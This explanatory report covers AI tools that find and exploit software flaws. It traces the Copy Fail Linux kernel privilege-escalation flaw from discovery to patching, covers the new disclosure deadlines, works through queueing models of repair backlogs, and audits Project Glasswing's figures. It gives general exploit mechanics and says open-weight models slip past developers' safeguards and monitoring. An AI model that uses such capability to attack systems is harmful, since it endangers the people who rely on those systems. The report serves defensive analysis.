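# Security bottlenecks when attackers and defenders both use AI to find software vulnerabilities

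## How a software flaw becomes an attack, and where AI has made the work cheap

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Large programs have always contained vulnerabilities, but for most of computing history few people had the skill to find the serious ones, and fewer could write a reliable exploit. During 2026, AI models became good enough at both tasks, and cheap enough, that the shortage of skill no longer offers much protection.

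A bottleneck is the step that limits the pace of a whole process. Finding flaws used to be the bottleneck for both attackers and defenders. Many people in security now think the bottleneck has moved to slower work: getting fixes onto machines, coping with machines that nobody can fix, limiting what an intruder can do, and restoring service after a break-in. Others expect easier discovery to favour defenders. Which side is right depends on the steps between a flaw and an attack. One flaw from the spring of 2026 went through nearly all of these steps.

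### The life of a flaw

Copy Fail is a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)*, kernel developers added an encryption component in 2011, gave ordinary programs access to such components in 2015, and sped up the code in 2017 by letting it work in place in memory. Each change was reasonable by itself, but together they allowed anyone with an ordinary account to overwrite four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of a file. A user who does that to a trusted system program can become administrator of the whole machine.

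Nobody noticed the flaw for almost nine years, until the security firm Theori scanned the kernel's cryptographic code with an AI tool. Theori's page *Copy Fail* says the flaw turned up after about an hour of scan time. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* credits the tool with only part of the discovery, so a researcher's judgement about where to look probably mattered too.

The steps after that took much longer than an hour. Theori's Taeyang Lee reported the flaw privately to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and on 1 April the kernel's developers fixed it in the main Linux source code by undoing the 2017 change. This stage is remediation, the work the software's maker does to get from a confirmed vulnerability to a released patch. But most people get Linux from distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat, which package the kernel and release updates on their own schedules.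 On 29 April Theori published the flaw along with a working exploit, a script of 732 bytes. A day later CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel, though Tenable's list for the same day has one exception, Arch Linux. By then the fix had been in the public source code for four weeks.

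Deployment is the installation of a released patch by the software's users. For Copy Fail, it could barely start before May. Help Net Security reported that on 4 May Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Fedora had patches, while Red Hat Enterprise Linux customers were still waiting. By then the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and had given federal civilian agencies until 15 May to deal with it. The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and a given machine is unpatched. For a Red Hat server, that window had already been open for at least five days.

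In the meantime, administrators could switch off the affected kernel component or stop programs from opening a connection to it. CERT-EU judged that blocking connections effectively prevented the attack even on an unpatched kernel. Blocking connections is an example of execution control, meaning limits on which code may run on a machine and what running code may reach. Switching off the component was less dependable because some systems have it built into the kernel, where the usual command for disabling it did nothing.

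### The attacker's side

Attackers also work in sequence. They write an exploit, list the machines vulnerable to it, gain access to one, and then widen that access. Theori's publication gave them the exploit. Listing vulnerable machines has also become easier. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warned defenders that AI models are very good at spotting known flaws in unpatched systems.

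Copy Fail doesn't help with the third step, because an attacker must already have a foothold on the machine, perhaps through a flaw in a website or a stolen login. It is very useful for the fourth step. The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw* describes how an intruder inside one container (an isolated compartment that cloud companies use to run programs) could break out and take control of the server underneath. The matching defence between machines is segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest.

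A vulnerability is a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch is available. It is an N-day once it is public, and usually patched, but not yet fixed on every machine. Copy Fail fell between the two, because on 29 April a patch was available to people who compile their own kernels and to almost nobody else. Attacks seem to have followed at once, since UCLA (2026) passed on a report of them on 30 April. At about the same time, The Record took the flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue as a sign that nobody had yet seen it used, but CISA listed it a few days later, which suggests that the UCLA report was right.

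### Coordinated disclosure

Theori's private report in March followed the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker in confidence, allows a fixed time for a patch, and then publishes the details. The delay keeps the details from attackers while the maker works on a patch, and the deadline keeps the maker from putting it off. The limit has normally been 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, followed a *90+30 policy*. If a maker released a patch within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. The team generally published on day 90 if the maker missed the deadline. For flaws that attackers were already using, the limit was seven days.

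Theori did not have to follow that rule, and it published on day 37, four weeks after the kernel fix. Under the 90+30 standard, that was about right if the 30 days start when the kernel's developers finish the fix, but much too early if they start when users can install it.

In November 2026 two prolific finders of software flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other, both because of AI. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would now publish flaws a flat 90 days after reporting them, without the extra 30 days it used to allow after a patch. The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch protects nobody and creates a false sense of secrecy. The cuts are staged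 because software makers told the team that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while the makers were still rebuilding their processes.

From January 2027, the AI company Anthropic will move to shorter disclosure deadlines of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as the main reason. Different models will increasingly find the same bugs, so a privately reported flaw does not stay secret for long. But Anthropic still withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, a pause that Project Zero has dropped as pointless.

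Copy Fail does not quite settle who is right. The first reports of attacks came after Theori published its exploit, although the fix had been public for four weeks by then, which suggests that silence delayed attacks somewhat. But the exploit changes only memory and leaves no trace on disk, so earlier attacks could easily have gone unseen.

### What has become cheap

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that much ordinary software was safe partly because the few people able to write exploits focused on prestigious targets such as web browsers. They ignored the routers, printers and databases found in every regional bank and hospital chain, because a ransom from a hospital was worth less to them than a reliable way into Chrome. An AI model can be run on tedious or obscure targets as readily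 as on a browser. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to Ptacek a method that needs very little expertise. A short script prompts the model to look for an exploitable flaw starting from each file of a project in turn, and a second pass checks every report. Almost all the resulting reports were real.

AI has made both finding flaws and writing exploits cheap. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, collected the figures that Anthropic released with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A scan of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be, so a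 fairer price is some hundreds of dollars per finding. In under a day and for less than $2,000, the model also turned a known Linux kernel flaw into a working exploit that gives an attacker administrator rights. Such work had taken skilled researchers days or weeks.

Patches are a harder case. The same analysis cites a test by Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated bug-fixing. The team ran ten combinations of coding tool and AI model on 63 real crashes. The best combination correctly patched about 71% of them, up from about 52% a year earlier. Even with the best combination, about 20% of patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. Some changed the program's normal behavior. Others treated only the symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory that overflowed without fixing the miscalculation that caused the overflow. To find these errors, the team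 had to read all 630 patches by hand. Checking fixes is therefore already more of a bottleneck than writing them, though the error rate is falling quickly.

### Who can do this now

For a few months, only selected organisations had access to the strongest tools. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and in April it declined to release the model generally. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. In June it added about 150 more. A week later it made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

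These safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. The UK's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's best model from February. Also in June, the intelligence and security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read it as an admission that nobody can restrict the capability to benign users any longer.

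In August the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of evaluation with security partners, then released them under a permissive licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In June Anthropic had expected rival companies to need 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, but by late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that such models had arrived. In November the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another strong Chinese model, became public.

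### The claim and its rival

If attackers and defenders can both find flaws this easily, finding them no longer separates safe organisations from unsafe ones. Anthropic, which builds such tools, identified verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an article in the industrial trade press, makes the same point about factories, where finding flaws has become nearly effortless but patching them has not.

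The full claim extends beyond the software's maker to the people who run the software, and it has four parts. The first is deployment, because a patch protects only the machines that have it. The second is legacy systems, meaning equipment or software still in use that no longer receives patches or cannot practically be updated. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article that counts them as a growing risk. The third is execution control, which determines how much an intruder can do on the machines that will always remain vulnerable. ITOps Times argues for making this protection a separate layer between finding flaws and patching them. The fourth is recovery, meaning the restoring of trustworthy systems and normal service after a break-in, which affects how much damage is done when intruders succeed despite the other measures.

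The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects the opposite in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. He thinks the same tool helps defenders more, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers for good. Developers could scan their code with AI before release and ship it with no easily findable flaws. He also expects a lot of "instant software", programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation. Attackers will usually have no copy of such a program to study, and a flaw in it gives access to one network instead of a million.

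Schneier qualifies this heavily. Nobody knows how good AI will get at writing secure code or how fast customers will install that code, and attackers may learn to manipulate the defending AIs. More importantly, Schneier concedes that old software is harder to protect. Much of it has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched. If defenders can find flaws in it but cannot fix them, attackers will target it.

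Schneier's optimism is mostly about code that people have yet to write, while the four bottlenecks concern code already running, so the two views are less opposed than they look. Copy Fail supports both. An hour of scanning with 2026 tools might well have stopped the flaw before its release in 2017, but the scan came in 2026 and started a scramble across nearly every Linux server in the world. The two sides disagree about how long the old code will stay in service, and whether AI can speed up testing and installing fixes as much as it has sped up finding flaws.

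Old flaws last longest in critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, healthcare, communications and similar systems whose failure would harm a whole society. Much of it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and freezers. Operators have sound reasons to update these computers slowly. A patch that destabilises a water treatment plant is itself a serious accident, as ITOps Times points out, so large organisations test updates before installing them. Industrial software also tends to be old, and Ptacek notes that patching some devices means driving out to the site and pressing a physical button. If a flaw is in critical infrastructure and the maker cannot fix it within Anthropic's new deadlines of 30 or 45 days, Anthropic will agree a separate timeline. This spares the operator a public deadline, but another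 model could still find the same flaw in the meantime.

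## Two mathematical models of finding and fixing flaws

When AI makes flaws easier to find, the backlog of repairs grows. How much it grows, and for how long, depends on a few rates. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this relationship. Faghani's queueing model (June) covers defenders who find flaws faster than they can repair them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October) adds a growing number of attackers for each flaw. Nobody has fitted either model to field data, so they are useful for showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes.

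### The repair queue

Faghani represents an organisation as a network of connected computer systems. Each system has a pool of hidden flaws, and new code keeps adding more. Searching moves flaws from the pool into a queue, where they wait for staff who can repair only a limited number each month. Faghani suggests estimating that capacity from how fast an organisation closes tickets or installs patches, so the model can describe a software maker writing patches or a hospital installing them. In the model, when findings arrive faster than staff can handle them, staff also get worse at picking out the ones that matter.

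AI enters as a multiplier on discovery. Suppose a system has V hidden flaws, searchers find a fraction d of them each month, and staff can repair μ a month. If AI makes discovery k times faster, kdV flaws join the queue each month, and the backlog starts to grow when

k > μ / (dV)

The right-hand side is the critical speed-up. Suppose an organisation has 500 hidden flaws, finds 1% of them a month before AI, and can repair 20 a month. It finds 5 a month, well within its repair capacity, and its critical speed-up is 20 / 5 = 4.

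Now let AI make discovery ten times faster. At first 50 flaws a month come in and 20 go out, so the backlog grows by 30 a month. A manager who extended that line would expect 360 waiting flaws after a year. But every flaw found is one fewer left to find. If no new flaws appear, the backlog after t months is

500 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)) − 20t

The queue peaks near 117 flaws after about 9 months, when 200 flaws remain hidden and discovery has slowed to the 20 a month that staff can handle. It is empty after about 22 months.

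Adding enough staff during the surge to double capacity from 20 to 40 a month cuts the peak backlog by about 90%, to about 11, because the larger team nearly keeps up from the start. The backlog clears within five months.

### Temporary and lasting scarcity

Real software keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws. The table is for the same organisation. AI still makes discovery ten times faster, and capacity is back at 20 a month.

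| New flaws a month | Largest backlog | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117, after 9 months | after 22 months |
| 5 | 135, after 11 months | after 28 months |
| 15 | 203, after 19 months | after 70 months |
| 25 | no peak | never |

Faster discovery makes the surge sharper but doesn't change the long-run result. An organisation cannot keep finding more flaws than people create, so discovery eventually settles at the rate at which new flaws arrive. If fewer than 20 arrive a month, the shortage of repair capacity ends once the organisation has cleared the backlog of flaws in its old code, though at 15 a month that takes nearly six years. If more than 20 arrive, the shortage lasts until repair capacity grows or new code has fewer flaws.

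Repairs also add to the inflow of flaws, since a fix is new code. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measured this in the Linux kernel, where developers normally record which earlier change each fix repairs. Each fix led to about 0.08 further fixes within two years, a small effect at the normal pace of discovery. Beale estimates that if the recent pace lasted, the number of further fixes over five years would nearly double, from 0.09 to 0.17 per fix, and total repair work would rise to about two and a half times its old level. Repairs would generate more repairs without end only if discovery stayed at 20 to 25 times its historical rate.

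The kernel data can also be used to test whether the surge is temporary. By the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times its normal rate, after adjusting for better record-keeping. If the old flaws were running out, that rate would peak and fall, probably first in code that had already been searched thoroughly. Beale found no such peak in code of any age, and the rise was steepest in the oldest code. Exponential growth, linear growth and a curve that levels off fit the 2026 figures equally well, but they project rates of 25, 8 and 5 times normal, respectively, by the end of 2027.

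If the number of fixes levelled off in future, though, it would be hard to tell whether flaws were running out or maintainers had reached their limit, because Beale counted completed fixes. There are already some signs of strain. Contributors recorded a test for 12% of fixes to older code between April and September 2025, but for only 7% in the same months of 2026. The median time from writing a fix to accepting it into the kernel rose only slightly, from 4.8 days to 5.2, so a backlog does not seem to have formed.

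The worked example also assumes that every hidden flaw is equally easy to find, which favors defenders. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used an earlier model in which the rate of discovery falls over time in proportion to t^(−α). The total number of discoveries approaches a ceiling if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. They put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzing, which throws random inputs at a program until it crashes, and at about 0.4 for crowds of people who hunt flaws for rewards. In their projection, simple fuzzing stopped finding new flaws after a few months, while the human crowds were still finding them after ten years.

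An AI tool that only searches faster empties the pool sooner, but one that detects new kinds of mistake enlarges it, so code that an older model had searched thoroughly can fill the queue again. Beale's result for the oldest code looks more like a larger pool, since years of human review and fuzzing had already removed the easy flaws. If each new generation of models enlarges the pool, a series of temporary surges could feel much like a lasting shortage.

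### Who waits, and for how long

Many real queues had no spare capacity even before the surge. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, studied 2,000 tickets each from the public trackers of Apache and Mozilla, two large open-source organisations. About 94% of the Apache tickets and nearly all the Mozilla ones joined queues where work was arriving at least as fast as staff finished it. For such a queue the critical speed-up is 1 or less, so any acceleration makes the backlog grow faster. However, the tickets include ordinary bugs, and many will probably never be finished because nobody needs them to be, so an overloaded tracker is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

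Whether the dangerous flaws wait matters more. Faghani's queue does not prioritize flaws by severity. When Stucke replayed the trackers' records with the same capacity but the most severe items first, critical tickets spent 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla. Handling severe items first helps only while critical items are a small share of the total, and AI tools may find so many serious flaws that those have to wait too.

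Faghani turns waiting into risk through the exposure window:

exposure window = repair time − exploit-writing time (or zero, if the repair comes first)

In the example, a flaw found at the peak of the backlog joins 117 others and waits nearly 6 months for repair. If an attacker needs a month to write an exploit, the flaw is exposed for almost 5 months. If AI cuts that to a day, exposure rises to almost 6 months. With repair capacity of 40 a month, the wait at the peak is only about 8 days, so an attacker who needs a month finishes after the flaw is fixed, but one who needs a day has about a week to use the exploit. Faster exploit writing therefore increases exposure most, in relative terms, for organisations that repair quickly, because they would otherwise fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

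The formula assumes that attackers and defenders both start when the flaw is discovered. If an attacker found it earlier, the exposure window is longer. When applied to a software maker's queue, the formula also leaves out the time users take to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson modelled that step using figures that predate modern AI, with half of machines patched after about 100 days. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, they found that the share of machines open to a working exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days. Eliminating the delay in writing patches barely lowered this share, but installing patches five times faster lowered it a lot. Exploits now take far less time to write, so slow installation does more harm than it did in their baseline.

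### Spread from one system to the next

An unrepaired flaw in one system can let an intruder into others. Faghani describes the connections with a matrix M, a table of how easily a break-in passes from each system to every other. Spread becomes self-sustaining when

ρ(M) > c

Here ρ(M), the spectral radius, is roughly the factor by which the number of compromised systems multiplies at each step, and c is a threshold that depends on how well defenders contain break-ins. Suppose each system connects to ten others, an intruder has a 15% chance of crossing any link before being caught, and the threshold is 1. Each break-in then leads to 1.5 more on average, and the intrusion spreads. If segmentation removes half of the links, each break-in leads to 0.75 more, and the intrusion dies out. The two halves of the model interact because a large backlog makes links easier to cross. But the spread also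 depends on how well the network is divided, so an organisation with a short backlog can still be in danger and one with a long backlog can survive.

Faghani tested this by simulating 260 systems under four scenarios to compare doubled repair capacity, segmentation, and both together. The network had a few heavily connected hubs, and discovery far outpaced repair. In the table of results, the model's measure of systemic risk was lower with doubled repair capacity (0.657) than with segmentation (0.828), and combining the two worked best. These results do not support the abstract's claim that segmentation can reduce the spread of break-ins in such networks more than faster repair alone.

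The paper's discussion limits its claim for segmentation to networks with hubs, strong connections and rapid discovery, but this test already had those conditions. Stronger segmentation might have beaten doubling the repair staff, and the simulation did not match the costs of the two options it compared. The results support a weaker claim, that repair and segmentation reduce risk in different ways and so add to each other. Because all the inputs are invented, a real hospital or utility cannot use the figures to decide which to buy first.

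### When attackers speed up too

In Faghani's model, a flaw becomes dangerous when somebody finds it, so finding flaws faster can make things worse. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, attackers look for flaws on their own. Each flaw starts out unknown to everyone. Defenders find it at a certain rate and then queue it for patching. Each active attacker draws in others, as happens when word of a working exploit spreads, and each attacker uses the flaw once and leaves.

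Three rates determine whether the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite. The attackers' net growth rate is the rate at which they attract others minus the rate at which they leave. The discovery rate is how quickly defenders notice a flaw. The effective patching rate is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear, because only the excess reduces the backlog. The expected number is finite only if the attackers' net growth rate is lower than both of the other rates. Otherwise, the number of attackers grows faster than the chance that a flaw is still open falls, and the few flaws that stay open for a very long time dominate the average.

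Their numerical example doubles the capabilities of both sides.

| Rate | Before AI | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' net growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | no finite average |

Patching was the weaker defence before AI, but after the doubling it is comfortably fast and discovery has become the limit. The gains are uneven because attacker growth and spare patching capacity are each the difference between two rates, and the example doubles only the larger one. It doubles the rate at which attackers attract others (0.4) but not the rate at which they leave (0.25), and the patching rate (1) but not the rate of new flaws (0.8). Discovery has no rate subtracted from it, so it only doubles and falls behind.

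The result therefore depends on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues hold the exploit rate fixed, although faster exploitation is one of the main advantages AI gives attackers. If that rate doubles as well, their formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far better for defenders than the original 34. This improvement is a little artificial, because attackers in the model leave once they succeed, so faster success gives them less time to attract others. A real ransomware gang with a working exploit would move on to the next victim. If the arrival rate of new flaws doubles too, every rate has doubled and the expected number returns to 34 exploits per flaw, with twice as many flaws arriving in the same time.

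*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model from an overlapping team that gave the same kind of result. Speeding everything up fourfold left the distribution of the backlog unchanged but raised successful exploits from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, so a security team that tracked only the size of its backlog would miss the increase. When only the attackers' side sped up, successful exploits rose to 13.23.

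Defenders can also avoid the bad outcome by dividing their effort differently. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity, exploits are fewest when discovery and effective patching are equally fast. In the doubled example, defenders would move capacity from patching to discovery until both run at 0.85, which lowers the expected number of exploits to about 4. They assume that a unit of discovery takes the same resources as a unit of patching. With AI, discovery probably takes far fewer, which makes the shift even easier and leaves patching as the more resource-intensive part.

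The infinite average deserves caution too, because it depends on a supply of attackers and targets that never runs out. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest over time. In that version, the expected number of exploits stays finite as long as staff patch flaws faster than new ones arrive. If new flaws arrive faster than staff can patch them, the backlog grows without limit, as in Faghani's model, and the lasting kind of scarcity returns.

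An older paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), supports the general point that equal growth on both sides can still favour one of them. It analysed attacks through undiscovered software flaws and found that growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. This is to be expected if the supply of flaws can be exhausted, since enough searching by defenders leaves little for attackers to find.

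The models differ on discovery because they make different assumptions about whether attackers would have found the same flaws anyway. If a flaw would have stayed hidden, as Copy Fail apparently did for almost nine years, finding it creates work and perhaps danger. If attackers' AI models will soon find it anyway, defenders gain by finding it first. Anthropic has announced shorter disclosure deadlines because it expects flaws to be rediscovered often. That expectation favours Cosandal and colleagues' assumption for the years ahead.

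Data exist for the defenders' half of these models. Yun and colleagues fitted their queue to 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and closely reproduced the distribution of backlog sizes. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, used the opening and closing times of security tickets at a logistics company to infer the size of its security team. For one period they estimated 107 people, against 106 in the company's records, but they overestimated the team's daily output by about 39%. An organisation can thus make a fair estimate of its repair staff from its own tickets, but neither dataset records attacks, so the number of flaws still hidden and the speed at which attackers gather remain guesses.

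## Project Glasswing: did fixing keep up with finding?

Project Glasswing sped up discovery for many defenders at once, so its results can be compared with the queue models. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Over the same months, the large companies in the programme published more than twice as many flaws as before, relative to firms outside it, but there is no sign that they took longer to fix them.

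### The programme

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could run Claude Mythos Preview on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for them and the 40-odd other organisations it admitted, and gave $4 million to open-source foundations to help maintainers handle the vulnerability reports. The free usage was thus worth up to 25 times the donations, although partners could also use the model to write fixes.

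The June expansion brought in power, water, healthcare and communications organisations from more than 15 countries. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations and noted that Anthropic would not name the new ones. In October Anthropic moved the members into a wider scheme that has three levels of access and that any security team can apply to join.

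### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic also ran the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results as a funnel on 22 May. The funnel starts with 23,019 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any crashes or suspected flaws that the model produces, before a person has looked at them. The model rated 6,202 of the candidates high or critical in severity.

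People then had to check the candidates. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did a little. For each candidate, they reproduced the problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. By 22 May they had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Of those, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. The model was much better at identifying real flaws than at judging their severity. At the same rates, the full 6,202 would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

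Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Another 827 had passed the checks and were waiting for Anthropic to report them. That queue and the queue of flaws still to be checked were each longer than the list of flaws maintainers had left to patch.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still early in the 90-day period that maintainers get before publication. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some patches. Third, maintainers were overloaded, a problem Anthropic said its own reports were making worse. Several maintainers said they had very little spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Serious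 flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so the true figure is probably longer.

### Doubts about the count

Schneier (2026) was not satisfied with these explanations. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he welcomed the findings but called the near-absence of patches weird, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not open to inspection. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about secrecy has held up better than this denial. Government evaluators have since published scores that count against him on the related skill of writing exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which tests that skill, while the best model from another US developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5,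 scored 40.7.

Anthropic published a ledger that lists a coded fingerprint of each finding, and it reveals the details once the disclosure period ends. The ledger hardly changed for three months. In June VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic was claiming 88 public advisories. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity checked the ledger again after an update in late August. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 fixed findings, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. The ledger also had 247 withdrawn and duplicate findings, more than the number fixed. In 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic told them about it, as one would expect when reports wait in a queue while other people search the same code.

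Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The outside firms agreed with the model far more often, giving the same rating in 88% of cases, but this is not surprising because Anthropic picks the findings it reports partly for their severity. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a flaw in code that an attacker can never reach is not urgent to them. Part of the backlog is therefore probably sensible prioritising. In one small example, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos, which turned out to be three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability.

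### How the funnel has moved

Anthropic last updated its dashboard on 2 November. Its figures are best compared with the May figures for flaws of every severity, which The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) reproduced, because the 75 patches out of 530 cover only serious flaws.

| Step, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
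| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainer has replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms checked candidates much faster, and the share that proved real rose from 91% to 94%. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. More patches did arrive with time, so Anthropic's first reason was partly right.

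But patches did not keep up with reports. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100, so the number reported but not patched grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month before the late August update and slightly fewer after it, although the model produced 3,100 new candidates in the first period and 11,800 in the second. By late August, the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, they would cover only about 40% of them.

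The number of flaws that the firms had confirmed but nobody had yet reported to a maintainer through this route also grew, from about 1,260 in May to about 4,150 in November. Some are duplicates of known problems, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them, and it calls human checking the rate-limiting step.

Nearly two thirds of the reports in the November totals (3,225) went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of the flaws counted as waiting for a patch do not exist. Anthropic also stopped counting many earlier reports after finding that they were duplicates, which is why three of its totals fell between October and November. Maintainers had replied to 91% of reports in May and 71% in November, a drop that looks more like fatigue than a counting problem.

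### What an accepted fix costs

Cheaper discovery does not do much for a maintainer, and a simple cost model shows why. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break the cost of a fix into stages. Rearranged slightly, their formula is

cost per accepted fix = (g + v) / p + r + t

where g is the cost of generating one candidate, v the cost of checking it, p the share of candidates that are real, r the cost of preparing a patch with its tests and explanation, and t the maintainer's cost of reviewing and releasing it.

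In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a candidate vulnerability costs $20 to generate and $300 to check, and 90% of candidates are real. The patch takes $800 of work and the maintainer's review another $300, so each accepted fix costs about $1,456. If AI made generating candidates free, that cost would fall by $22, or 1.5%. If AI halved the work of preparing patches, it would fall by $400.

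The cost of checking also depends heavily on p. If only one candidate in five is real, as with curl, checking costs $1,500 per real flaw instead of $333. Anthropic bears that cost when it pays the outside firms, but when a stranger sends an unchecked AI report, the maintainer has to do the checking, usually unpaid. Maintainers therefore have good reason to resent the flood of reports, even if every real flaw in it is worth knowing about.

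### The partner companies

The programme's large companies are a different case, and the best evidence on them comes from a November 2026 study by the economist Thomas Mosk. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the published flaws of 13 firms with those of 267 Chinese firms, month by month from October 2025 to September 2026. The 13 are the twelve launch organisations, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk could not run an experiment because Anthropic chose the partners, but Chinese firms could serve as a comparison group because Anthropic has barred companies controlled from China or Russia from all its models since before Mythos existed.

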